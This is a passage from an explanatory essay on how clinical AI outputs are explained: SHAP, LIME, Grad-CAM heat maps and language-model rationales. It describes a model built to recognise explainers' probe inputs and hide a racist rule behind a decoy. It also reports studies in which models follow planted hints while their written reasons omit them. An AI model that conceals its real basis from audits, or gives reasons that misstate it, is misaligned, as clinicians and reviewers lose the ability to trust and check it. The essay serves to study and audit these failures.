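as small as possible, where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the real model's score for it, and π(z) = exp(−D² ÷ σ²) is the weight for a copy at distance D from the patient. The person who sets up the software chooses σ, which determines how far "close to this patient" extends, and usually also limits how many inputs g may use.

The choice of σ can determine how much weight an input gets. Suppose the model's score is flat while lactate is under 3, climbs steeply between 3 and 4, and is flat again above 4, and that the woman's lactate is 5. If σ is so small that nearly all the weight falls on copies with a lactate between 4.5 and 5.5, the score hardly varies with lactate among them, so lactate gets a weight of about zero. If σ is large enough to include copies with a lactate from 1 to 9, lactate gets a large weight. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a model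 is highly non-linear near the patient, there may be no faithful explanation this simple. They suggest measuring how well the simple formula fits the copies and showing the user the result, which would at least warn doctors about the explanations that fit worst.

The explanation also depends on which copies the software happens to draw. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this because copies that differ greatly from the original get little weight. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) later demonstrated sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that the results can vary with how the software generates its samples. The guide adds that LIME's weights, unlike SHAP's shares, do not sum to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline,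 so readers cannot easily check whether something is missing.

Sampled versions of SHAP also vary by chance. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that rerunning KernelSHAP or LIME on an unchanged case changes the numbers. A reviewer who recomputes the explanation for the 02:10 alert may therefore get a different list from the one the doctor saw, even if nothing has gone wrong. Using the same random sample each time makes the results identical but no more accurate. A larger sample reduces the variation.

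The same paper examined a subtler change, converting exact numerical inputs into bands. This changed the predicted class in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases and hardly affected the model's overall ability to rank cases, yet a large majority of cases ended up with a materially different SHAP attribution. A supplier could make a similar change in a routine update, and the hospital would see almost the same alerts with different reasons beside them.

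### Related inputs

Filling gaps with other patients' values works well only if the inputs are unrelated, and in sick people they rarely are. For example, when blood pressure falls far enough, lactate rises. If the software combines the woman's lactate with the blood pressure of a healthy 20-year-old, it creates a patient the department almost never sees. The model learned from few or no such cases, so its score may be unreliable, but the software still includes it in the average.

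The software can instead average only over real patients whose lactate is similar to the woman's, and whose blood pressure therefore tends to be low too. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way, then assume the inputs are unrelated to make the calculation practical. But this method has its own awkward consequence, which a second invented model illustrates. The model ignores blood pressure and gives the woman a risk score of 40% based on her lactate alone, compared with 5% for the average patient.

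If the software fills in missing values from random patients, blood pressure gets no share because the model doesn't use it, and lactate gets all 35 points. If the software averages over similar patients instead, blood pressure does get a share. People with blood pressure as low as hers often have raised lactate too, so their average score is, say, 15%. Blood pressure therefore adds 10 points if it is counted first and none if it is counted second, for an average of 5. The screen would show 5 points for blood pressure and 30 for lactate.

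Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent. Otherwise, a hospital must accept either a calculation that includes some impossible patients or one that gives some credit to inputs the model does not use. For a reviewer checking what determined a particular output, including impossible patients seems better, because the shares at least describe the model's own calculation.

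Related inputs can also split the credit between them. If the record in the first model holds two blood pressure readings that carry the same information, similar-patient averaging raises lactate's share from 19 to 22 points and gives each blood pressure reading 6.5. Blood pressure as a whole loses 3 points because the record contains it twice, and it could drop off a screen that shows only the two or three largest influences. Developers can avoid this by treating closely related measurements as a single input when they calculate the shares.

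### Contributions are not causes

Even a correctly calculated share describes only how the model uses an input. An accurate attribution for the Microsoft Research pneumonia model would have given asthma a negative share. A doctor would have been wrong to conclude from this that asthma protects people from pneumonia, because the asthma patients' low risk came from intensive care.

Some models may also use the fact that a doctor ordered a lactate test, whatever the result, because doctors order it when they are worried. If "lactate ordered" received a large share of the score, that share would reflect the doctor's own suspicion but be presented as a finding. Sarpong and Commey describe confusing attribution with causation as a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high. Learning what would happen if somebody changed the patient's blood pressure, rather than the number in the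 record, requires a causal model or a trial.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept this. They write that explanations are generally not evidence of treatment effects, and that a share has a causal interpretation only if the model itself is causal. They defend attribution more modestly, as a way for clinicians to judge individual predictions. An entry in a health record has a plain meaning, unlike a pixel in a scan, so a clinician who sees that body mass index and glucose dominate a prediction can consider whether that is sensible. She may also notice that the system has treated a laboratory result that worries her as harmless, and decide not to rely on the prediction for this patient.

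This seems the best argument for showing doctors each input's share of the score. It requires that the inputs near the top of the list are the ones that most affected the score, but the doctor does not have to believe that lactate contributed exactly 19 points.

### When two methods give different reasons

It is hard to check whether a method ranks the right inputs highest, and different methods often rank different inputs highest. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often methods disagree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, 21 of whom had often encountered conflicting explanations. The interviewees cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down, but they did not expect the numbers themselves to match.

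The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Suppose one method lists lactate, blood pressure and breathing rate as the top three influences on the woman's score, and another lists blood pressure, age and lactate. Two of the three inputs appear on both lists, so their feature agreement is two thirds. No input is in the same position on both lists, so their rank agreement is zero.

They then applied six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, to models trained on records of criminal defendants, loan applications, news articles and photographs. One model was a neural network that used seven inputs to predict whether COMPAS, an existing program for scoring defendants, had rated a person as high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs ran in opposite directions for multiple defendants. The team had used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize,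 or far more than earlier work recommended, so random sampling is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. Disagreement tended to be greater for the loan data, which had 20 inputs.

None of the data were medical, and the methods did not always disagree. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90. It is therefore unclear how much the methods would disagree about an emergency department's sepsis model, although such models usually have more inputs than the seven in the data on defendants.

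Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, and neither is wrong. In the earlier example of a score that is flat above a lactate of 4, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives lactate no weight, because a slightly different lactate would not change the score. SHAP can give it a large share, because the patient's lactate is far from that of the average patient. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which method is correct is usually ill-posed. That is fair to the methods, but a clinician could not tell from a screen headed "main factors" which calculation the supplier had chosen. When Krishna and colleagues asked the specialists how they would choose between conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission that they did not know.

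*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) describes a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that an intensive care patient will trigger a hospital's early-warning score. For one patient whose deterioration it predicted correctly, two attribution methods each listed three main factors. The vital sign that later set off the alarm was the top factor on one list but was missing from the other. For a second patient, both lists included the triggering sign, but at different ranks. The 14 clinicians who took part were mostly untroubled as long as the alerts were accurate.

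The example cannot establish that the first list is the better explanation, even though it looks more convincing. The vital sign that set off the alarm describes the patient some hours later, and the model may have made its correct prediction from something else. In that case, the less convincing list was the faithful one. Agreement between the lists would not have shown that either was faithful. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* points out that two methods can agree without either being faithful to the model. For instance, LIME and KernelSHAP can both rely on the model's scores for patients who could not exist.

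### Models built to hide what they use

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that someone could deliberately exploit those impossible patients. They began with a model that labelled defendants high-risk by race alone. They then trained a second program to tell genuine records from the altered copies that LIME and SHAP create, which was fairly easy. The combined system applied the racist rule to genuine records and used a harmless decoy input, invented for the purpose, to score the altered copies.

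Real defendants therefore faced the same discrimination as before, while the explanation methods mostly analysed scores based on the decoy. With one decoy, LIME ranked it above race for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84%. SHAP was harder to fool when there were two decoys, partly because its shares have to add up to the score, which tends to spread the credit over several inputs.

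This result is now old, and it concerns deliberate fraud in criminal justice and credit data. Cinà and colleagues answer that every technology can fail, and that the remedy is to keep unrealistic records out of the SHAP calculation. *SHLIME* (2025) is one later attempt at a defence. Reviewers need not suspect suppliers of sepsis alerts of anything similar, but the experiment still limits what they can conclude from an attribution that shows nothing wrong. For example, if a patient's insurance status receives no share of the score, that is only weak evidence that the model ignores it. A useful second check is to compare the model's scores for real patients with different insurance, although differences in illness between the groups could also produce a gap.

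### Why the alert came at 02:10

Even if all these difficulties were solved and the reviewer had shares for the 02:10 alert that everyone accepted, she would still not know why the alert came 50 minutes after the laboratory recorded the lactate.

A Shapley calculation uses only the model, the patient's values and the comparison group. Two hospitals could run the same software but update scores differently. One recalculates them once an hour, at ten past. The other recalculates them constantly, but a faulty connection holds back the lactate until 02:09. At 02:10 both systems have the same model, the same values for the woman and the same comparison group, so the formula gives shares of 19 and 16 in both. No improvement in the method could make the shares differ, because the formula does not use the time at which a value arrived.

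The other possible explanation was that the score had stayed under 30% until the woman's breathing rate rose at 02:05. Adding breathing rate as a third input does not help, because its share would be exactly the same in the hospital with the faulty connection, where her breathing rate had also risen by 02:10.

The reviewer can determine which of these happened only from a log of input times and scores. If the log contains a score of 28% at 01:25, with the lactate already included, attribution becomes useful again. She can divide both scores among their inputs, using the same comparison group, and see which input accounts for most of the 12-point rise by 02:10. She can also divide a score that never set off an alert, which lets her review the case of a patient the system missed.

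### What emergency tools show

Products may not display shares. The TREWS page marked the most important measurements with a star. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* describes an algorithm that predicts the risk of several outcomes within seconds, recommends a triage level and "provides an explanation for the decision". That explanation could be a set of shares, a rule or a sentence of text. A hospital considering buying such a tool should find out which kind of explanation it gives and how the software produces it, because each kind can go wrong differently.

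Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, was the first AI tool for sepsis that the FDA authorised, according to MedTech Dive. It uses 22 measurements, including breathing rate, blood pressure and white blood cell count, to estimate the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. Digital Watch's *FDA approves new AI tool for sepsis detection* adds that it sorts patients into four risk levels. A doctor who sees only the score and level still has to find out which of the 22 measurements put a patient in a high level.

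The FDA (2024) placed the product in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, as a "software device to aid in the prediction or diagnosis of sepsis". The agency's definition of this device type, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, says that clinicians should not use it as the sole factor in assessing whether a patient has sepsis, and excludes using it to monitor a patient's response to sepsis treatment. Any display of shares would need to carry the warning about monitoring prominently. If the woman's blood pressure recovers after a litre of fluid, blood pressure's share of her score will probably shrink, and a doctor could easily take that as a sign that the infection is under control.

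## How heat maps explain readings of scans and heart tracings

A single pixel means nothing to a doctor, unlike a lactate result, so software usually explains its reading of a scan with a heat map, a coloured overlay on the parts of the image that most affected the output. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists, heat maps are the most widely used kind of explanation in radiology, and Grad-CAM is one of the most common ways to produce them.

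### Grad-CAM step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents a technique for convolutional neural networks, which detect patterns in an image through a series of layers. Each layer produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly a particular pattern appears at each position. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to complex patterns such as parts of objects. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are most complex and the grids still record position.

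Suppose a 24-year-old man has fallen on his hand, and a network gives his wrist X-ray a high score for fracture. To keep the numbers small, let the last layer have only two feature maps of four squares each. The software first works out a gradient for every square, meaning how much the fracture score would change if the number in that square rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over each feature map to get that map's weight:

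αₖ = (1 ÷ Z) × Σ ∂y ÷ ∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the fracture score before the network converts it to a probability, Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of feature map k, and Z is the number of squares. Next, the software multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results square by square, and replaces any negative total with zero:

heat(i, j) = max[0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j)]

| Square | Map 1: value (gradient) | Map 2: value (gradient) | Weighted sum | Heat |
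|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 (0.3) | 3 (−0.4) | −0.6 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 (1.2) | 1 (−0.4) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bottom left | 1 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 (0.5) | 2 (0) | −0.4 | 0 |

The gradients average 0.5 for map 1 and −0.2 for map 2, so the top right square gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative totals to keep only the regions that raise the score for the finding. Without this step, their maps sometimes spread beyond the object and located it less well.

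Finally, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the image, blends neighbouring values and colours the result. The networks in the original paper had grids of 14 by 14 squares. On a wrist image 14 cm wide, each square would be a centimetre wide, so the smooth edges of the coloured patch come from the blending. The map can indicate a part of the wrist but is too coarse to trace a fracture line.

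### What the colour means

Red over the top right of the wrist on a heat map means roughly that a pattern there raised the network's fracture score. The map doesn't identify the pattern, which could be a break in the bone, an old healed injury or the edge of a splint. It also doesn't explain why that pattern should count towards a fracture.

Areas without colour are just as easy to misread. In the example, the top left square lowered the score, but it looks the same as a part of the image that had no effect. Averaging the gradients causes another error. Both gradients in the bottom left square are zero, so a slight change in the features there would not alter the score. The square still gets some heat because the software applies the average weight everywhere. Many displays also scale each map to its own highest value, which makes the hottest spot red whether the score is 90% or 9%.

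### Heart tracings

The same formula works for an electrocardiogram if stretches of time replace the squares. A standard tracing records ten seconds of the heart's activity from twelve viewpoints, called leads. If the network's last layer divides those ten seconds into 50 stretches, each lasts 0.2 seconds. One coloured stretch can therefore cover both the main spike of a heartbeat, which normally lasts about 0.1 seconds, and the ST segment immediately after it, which is often raised in a heart attack.

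A network may also combine the twelve leads in its early layers. Its map then shows when something mattered but not in which lead. Doctors need to know the lead to tell which part of the heart is short of blood. Even a separate map for each lead would not show whether the ST segment was raised or lowered. Some diagnoses have no obvious place to colour. In atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, doctors look for uneven gaps between beats and for the absence of the small wave that normally precedes each beat.

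A written finding such as "ST segment raised 2 mm in leads II, III and aVF" would be more useful to an emergency doctor than a heat map, because the doctor could check it against the tracing with a ruler. But if the software measures the ST segment separately, the finding may describe the tracing correctly without explaining the network's output.

### Maps that survive the loss of what the network learned

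A heat map that shows what determined a network's output should change if the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They reset a trained network's weights to random values, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputed the map at each step. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of more than 95% of their training images but could only guess on new ones.

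Grad-CAM's maps changed in both tests, as did maps of the plain gradient for each pixel. Guided Backpropagation, which traces the score back to individual pixels and discards negative values, produced almost the same map however many layers the team had randomised. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's to get a sharper picture. With some other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example: if a map stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

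Grad-CAM passed, so these results do not count against all heat maps. Passing shows only that a map depends on what the network learned, which is a minimum requirement for a faithful map. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) then questioned the test. In its experiments on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The paper concluded that the outcome depends on the images and the task, so the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of network and reported that the maps changed considerably. A hospital could reasonably ask a supplier for the same test on the product it is buying, because a result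 on photographs of birds may not hold for wrist X-rays.

### Agreement with radiologists

Another approach is to compare the coloured region with the finding's actual location. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with everyday photographs, drawing a box around the largest bright region of each map. The network named the main object correctly in about 70% of the photographs, and both the name and the box were right in 43%.

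In 2022 Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten common findings in chest X-rays. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that all seven consistently did worse than the radiologists, and quotes the team's conclusion that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". Part of any such gap comes from the maps' coarse grids. A common measure of agreement divides the area that two outlines share by the total area they cover. On a chest film 42 cm wide, each square in a 14 by 14 grid is 3 cm across. If the finding is 1 cm across and the map colours exactly the right square, the agreement is only one ninth, or 11%.

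Agreement with radiologists measures only how plausible a heat map is, so poor agreement can also mean that the map is faithful and the network used something other than the disease. The 2026 review for radiologists describes a plausible but unfaithful map as the more worrying kind, because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking.

Many recent studies still measure only plausibility. In *A multimodal deep learning model for predicting impending rupture*, two radiologists rated Grad-CAM maps for 33 patients with painful aortic aneurysms. They judged 26 plausible, five moderately plausible and two implausible. In one case the model missed, the colour lay on irrelevant structures nearby, which might have alerted a doctor. The map for the one false alarm was moderately plausible, with colour around the aneurysm, so it would have given little warning. *PulmoX-Net* reports that clinicians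 reviewed 100 maps for chest X-rays the model had classified correctly and saw signs of attention to artefacts in nine.

Heat maps are even harder to use when the result is negative. *TrustNet*, a study of stroke detection on CT, includes maps for six images. In missed strokes, the colour was diffuse or in the wrong place. In healthy brains, there was little colour, or it lay on areas of no diagnostic importance. Six images are too few for a firm conclusion, but a doctor with a negative result and scattered colour would have trouble telling a missed stroke from a healthy brain.

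In *Beyond Post hoc Explanations*, Singh, Hathaway and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the faithfulness of heat maps across 67 imaging studies. They compared the importance a map gave to each region with the change in the output when that region was covered, and report a correlation of 0.54 for Grad-CAM. I am wary of this figure because the paper gives LIME a fidelity of 0.81 in one place and 30–40% in another.

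A location marked on a scan can look authoritative even when the detector that marked it is useless. In *Development and Validation of a Sham-AI Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a detector to act as a placebo. They tested it with 28 radiologists on scans from 300 patients, 50 of whom had brain aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery). The sham detector found none of the 50 but raised false alarms in 60 (24%) of the other patients. A standard detector found 96% and raised false alarms in 18%. Radiologists' sensitivity was 20.7 percentage points higher with the standard detector than with the sham.

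With the sham, radiologists' sensitivity and specificity were each 2.6 points lower than when they worked alone, which was within the margin the researchers had set. The radiologists abandoned 44 of 823 correct detections after seeing the sham's suggestions. The study measured the effect of false suggestions, though writers on explanation sometimes cite it as a test of heat maps. The protocol for a larger trial, *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), describes the suggestions as three-dimensional coordinates, which show the radiologist where to look but not how the model reached its result.

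### COVID-19 detectors that used the wrong evidence

Shortcut learning happens when a network relies on a feature that accompanies a disease in its training data but is not a sign of it. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in a journal in 2021) is the best worked example. Early in the pandemic, several groups had reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately on chest X-rays, but many of them had taken their positive and negative films from different places. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this arrangement with 112,120 negative films from one American hospital and 408 positive films from scientific articles and websites. A network could therefore use any difference between the two sources to tell positive films from negative ones.

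The networks did well on held-out films from the same sources but lost half their performance on films from Spain. The researchers then computed heat maps with Expected Gradients, a method that compares each film with COVID-negative films from the training data. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that radiographers place on a film to mark left or right, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

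A second method used a separate pair of networks to alter negative films to resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed how white the lungs looked, which is a genuine sign of the disease, but they also added or removed letters and changed the image borders.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested these suspicions by editing films. When they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative film, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative film (13.85 in natural log odds) and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative film up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive films, raised the odds about 700-fold. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the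 team audited hundreds of models to allow for chance variation in training.

Testing at another hospital would not have exposed every shortcut. Patient position differed between positive and negative films in both datasets, so a network could use it and still do fairly well elsewhere. This is a strong reason to examine heat maps during development as well as measure accuracy.

### One clinician and one film

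A doctor in an emergency department would have had much less evidence than DeGrave and colleagues. She might see only one film, with a positive result and a heat map. If the letter R is bright red and the lungs are not, she has good reason to distrust the output. If both have some colour, she cannot tell from the map how much the letter affected the result. She also cannot know that the letter's style differs between the two sources, because that is visible only across many films.

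Colour over the diaphragm would be less suspicious, because the lower lungs lie just above it and the coloured patch has blurred edges. On a negative film, the map might not have shown the shoulder shortcut. In the film that the researchers edited, the map highlighted the shoulders only after the researchers had moved them to the top corners. Before that, the network's output already depended partly on something missing from those corners.

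A shortcut can also lie in the same place as the disease. The 2026 review notes that networks have learned to recognise pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, from the drains that doctors insert to treat it. The drain passes into the same space as the air, so a map that highlights it can look correct. In the emergency department, such a network is likely to miss the patients who most need the diagnosis, because they do not have a drain yet.

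### Triage software that may not mark the image

Some emergency software in the United States does not show clinicians a heat map. Federal regulation 21 CFR 892.2080 defines a class of programs that analyse scans and notify clinicians when one looks urgent, for example because of a suspected bleed in the brain. By definition, these programs do not mark or highlight a specific location in the original image or direct the user's attention to one. They also do not remove scans from the reading queue, and normal reading remains the default for every patient. A supplier that wants its software to mark the suspected bleed needs authorisation under a different class.

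So a radiologist who receives an urgent notification at 3 am has to read the whole scan. This has the advantage that no coloured patch distracts her from the rest of it. But if she finds no bleeding, she cannot tell whether the software reacted to a harmless calcium deposit or to a small bleed she overlooked. An unflagged scan stays in the queue, but flagged scans may move ahead of it. If the patient who waited is harmed, the reviewer would need the logged scores and times, as with the late sepsis alert, and the time the radiologist opened the scan.

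### What a clinician can check

A doctor using a heat map should first check which finding it refers to, because a network that reports both fractures and dislocations can produce a different map for each. She can then look at the highlighted area without the overlay and decide whether the finding is there. If it is, her evidence is what she sees in the image, which the map helped her to find. She still has to examine the rest of the image, because the absence of colour does not rule anything out. Experiments can test whether doctors who are given heat maps make better diagnoses.

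If the heat map highlights a letter, a drain or empty background, the doctor should give the output little weight until she has confirmed the finding herself. The network may still be right and the map poor. When two methods highlight different places, the review for radiologists warns against choosing the one that fits the doctor's own impression. It recommends checking the validation data, raising the discrepancy with the supplier or the hospital's data team, and judging the image independently.

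An incident reviewer can use heat maps to look for areas that a network misread. They helped researchers do this in *Evaluation of techniques to improve a deep learning algorithm*, a study of brain bleeds on CT, although the radiologists had disagreed about some of the apparent errors. The reviewer can also ask the supplier to rerun the same model with the suspicious part of the image covered. If covering the letter R lowers the score from 80% to 20%, the letter probably mattered, whatever the heat map showed. The supplier should also cover random patches of the same size as a control, because covering any part of a film creates an image unlike those the network was trained on, which could itself change the score.

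## Whether a language model's written reasons show how it reached its answer

A language model's written rationale for its diagnosis is easier for a doctor to read than a list of shares or a coloured overlay. Researchers call the rationale a chain of thought when it works through steps on the way to an answer. The way models produce text does not guarantee that a rationale records how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like such a record.

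### How a model produces its reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model produces its written reasons in the same way as its answer, and no separate component observes the calculation and reports on it.

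If the answer comes first, the probability of the whole response is

P(answer | case) × P(reasons | case, answer)

where the vertical bar means "given". The reasons cannot have influenced the answer, because the model had already written it. If the reasons come first, the probability is

P(reasons | case) × P(answer | case, reasons)

and the reasons can influence the answer, because they are now part of the text the model works from. But the case is still in that text too. If the triage note alone makes one diagnosis almost certain, the model will probably give that diagnosis whatever reasons come in between.

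Training does not ensure that a language model's written reasons show how it reached its answer. Developers mostly train models to continue human writing, give responses that people rate highly and get answers right. A model can do all of these well while giving reasons that sound like a doctor's but do not describe its own calculation.

### Convincing reasons and faithful ones

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man comes to the emergency department with chest pain. The triage note mentions burning pain after a meal, some relief from an antacid, a normal first electrocardiogram, and a visit last week when another doctor diagnosed reflux. A language model ranks reflux as the most likely diagnosis and rates his case as low urgency. Its written reasons are the burning quality of the pain, the meal, the antacid and the normal electrocardiogram.

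All four reasons are in the note, and together they are convincing. But if someone deleted the sentence about last week's visit, ran the model 20 times, and got a heart attack as the first diagnosis every time, that would show that the earlier diagnosis had decided the answer, even though the rationale didn't mention it. A faithful rationale would have read "mainly because a doctor diagnosed reflux last week". That is less impressive but more useful, because the doctor would know that the answer was based on a colleague's opinion and was not an independent assessment.

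Clear writing is also a poor guide to whether the advice is right. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) had two critical care clinicians rate a language model's triage output for 40 emergency cases. On a six-point scale, the output averaged 5.98 for clarity and 5.94 for user trust, with lower marks for diagnostic accuracy. The clinicians were judging advice and a handover summary, not reasons alone. In a separate set of 10,030 cases, the same tool gave exactly the right urgency level in 57.5%, and it rated 67% of the patients in the most urgent category as less urgent than they were.

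A model's stated confidence may be no more reliable than its written reasons. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots gave a rationale and a confidence rating with each urgency level. Of 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 emergencies whose urgency the chatbots rated too low.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a rationale is faithful by adding a hint to the question, then checking whether the model's answer follows the hint and whether its rationale mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models misleading hints, such as earlier examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position, and found that the models followed the hints without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported similar omissions in models trained to reason at length.

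Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, repeated the test on 100 medical exam questions with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". ChatGPT chose the hinted answer in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, but the other two models' explanations almost never did.

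The older cue, a set of three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, no longer worked. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more robust, or that the exam questions were fairly easy.

A line that announces the correct answer is close to an instruction, so models unsurprisingly follow it. But emergency notes also contain many milder hints. In the Boston study of o1, for example, the triage text included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis. A doctor who asks a model for a second opinion needs to know whether its diagnosis depends on the one already in the note, and these results suggest that the rationale may omit this.

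Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete rationales as unfaithful. Any short text has to leave out most of a very large calculation. In their experiments on general reasoning tasks, many of the rationales that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, and for some models more than half were. When models could use more computation on each question, they mentioned the hint in up to 90% of cases in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint could change the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning did not mention it.

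This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false report. It is less help to the chest-pain patient's doctor, because the rationale left out the one item that decided the answer. Lack of space is unlikely to explain the differences between the models in the medical test, because Claude mentioned the hint most often even though Afolabi and colleagues limited its responses to 300 tokens, roughly 200 words.

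### Removing a reason

A second kind of test removes something the model has cited and checks whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting short, rewording or deleting steps in the written reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues required each reasoning step to include an exact quotation from the question, then blanked out the quoted passages in the question one at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

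Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 exam questions, then removed each concept from the question in turn. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts (21% when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong). Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but on average 9% of the concepts cited by either model appeared on both lists. Bolla and colleagues conclude that models can reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

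Redundant evidence is a more innocent explanation for part of this result. Suppose four findings point to a diagnosis and any three are enough to make it. Removing one finding never changes the answer, so the test counts all four as unnecessary even though the model used every one, and a good doctor would get the same score. Correct answers to easy questions are likely to have such redundancy. Wrong answers tend to be less stable, so almost any edit may change them. The models also sometimes gave different answers when asked the same question again, so some of the changes after a deletion may have been due to chance.

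Low scores on these tests therefore show that a doctor should not assume the answer depended on the reasons listed, but they do not prove that the models ignored the evidence they cited. Even if the chest-pain rationale cites the normal tracing, the model might give the same answer if the tracing were abnormal.

### Changing a clinical fact

When a question contains more evidence than the answer needs, changing one fact may not change the answer, but a tester can still check whether the reasons reflect the change. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, checked both the reasons and the answers on four sets of medical questions. They changed a patient's age or sex, turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or swapped words such as "mild" and "severe". In one question, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". The model's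 reasoning still discussed the acute illness, and its answer stayed the same.

Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. An unchanged answer therefore does not indicate a fault, but reasons based on the evidence should at least mention the new fact. The results below are for 11 open models, whose reasoning the researchers could read. Xu and colleagues do not state two of the figures, which were calculated by subtraction.

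| | Answer changed | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons mentioned the new fact | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Reasons did not mention it | 16.6% | 72.9% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the 72.9%. Some of those cases may be harmless, because a model can take account of a fact without restating it. The 16.6% is arguably more worrying for an incident reviewer, because in those cases the answer changed after an edit that the reasons did not mention. Some of those changes could again be due to chance.

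The researchers also damaged the reasoning, by deleting steps or changing a key word, and let the model continue from there. Across 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the median effect on accuracy was about zero. Asking the open models to reason step by step did not generally improve their accuracy either. The models seem not to have needed the written steps to answer these questions.

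Most of the open models were small, and all the questions were multiple choice. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical reasoning. It recommends extending these tests to free-text lists of diagnoses, which are closer to what an emergency doctor would request. Written steps might matter more on a long, difficult case than on an exam question the model can answer at once. Until someone tests that on the product a hospital uses, the hospital has no good reason to treat the product's rationales as records of how it reached its answers.

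### ChatGPT Health and the asthma patient

A language model's written reasons can also openly conflict with its advice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers the public's health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an independent evaluation of the tool that Ramaswamy and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. They wrote 60 scenarios covering 21 specialties, and three physicians used guidelines from medical societies to set the correct urgency for each. The team collected 960 responses by running every scenario under 16 conditions, which varied details such as the patient's race, sex and insurance coverage, and whether somebody played down the symptoms.

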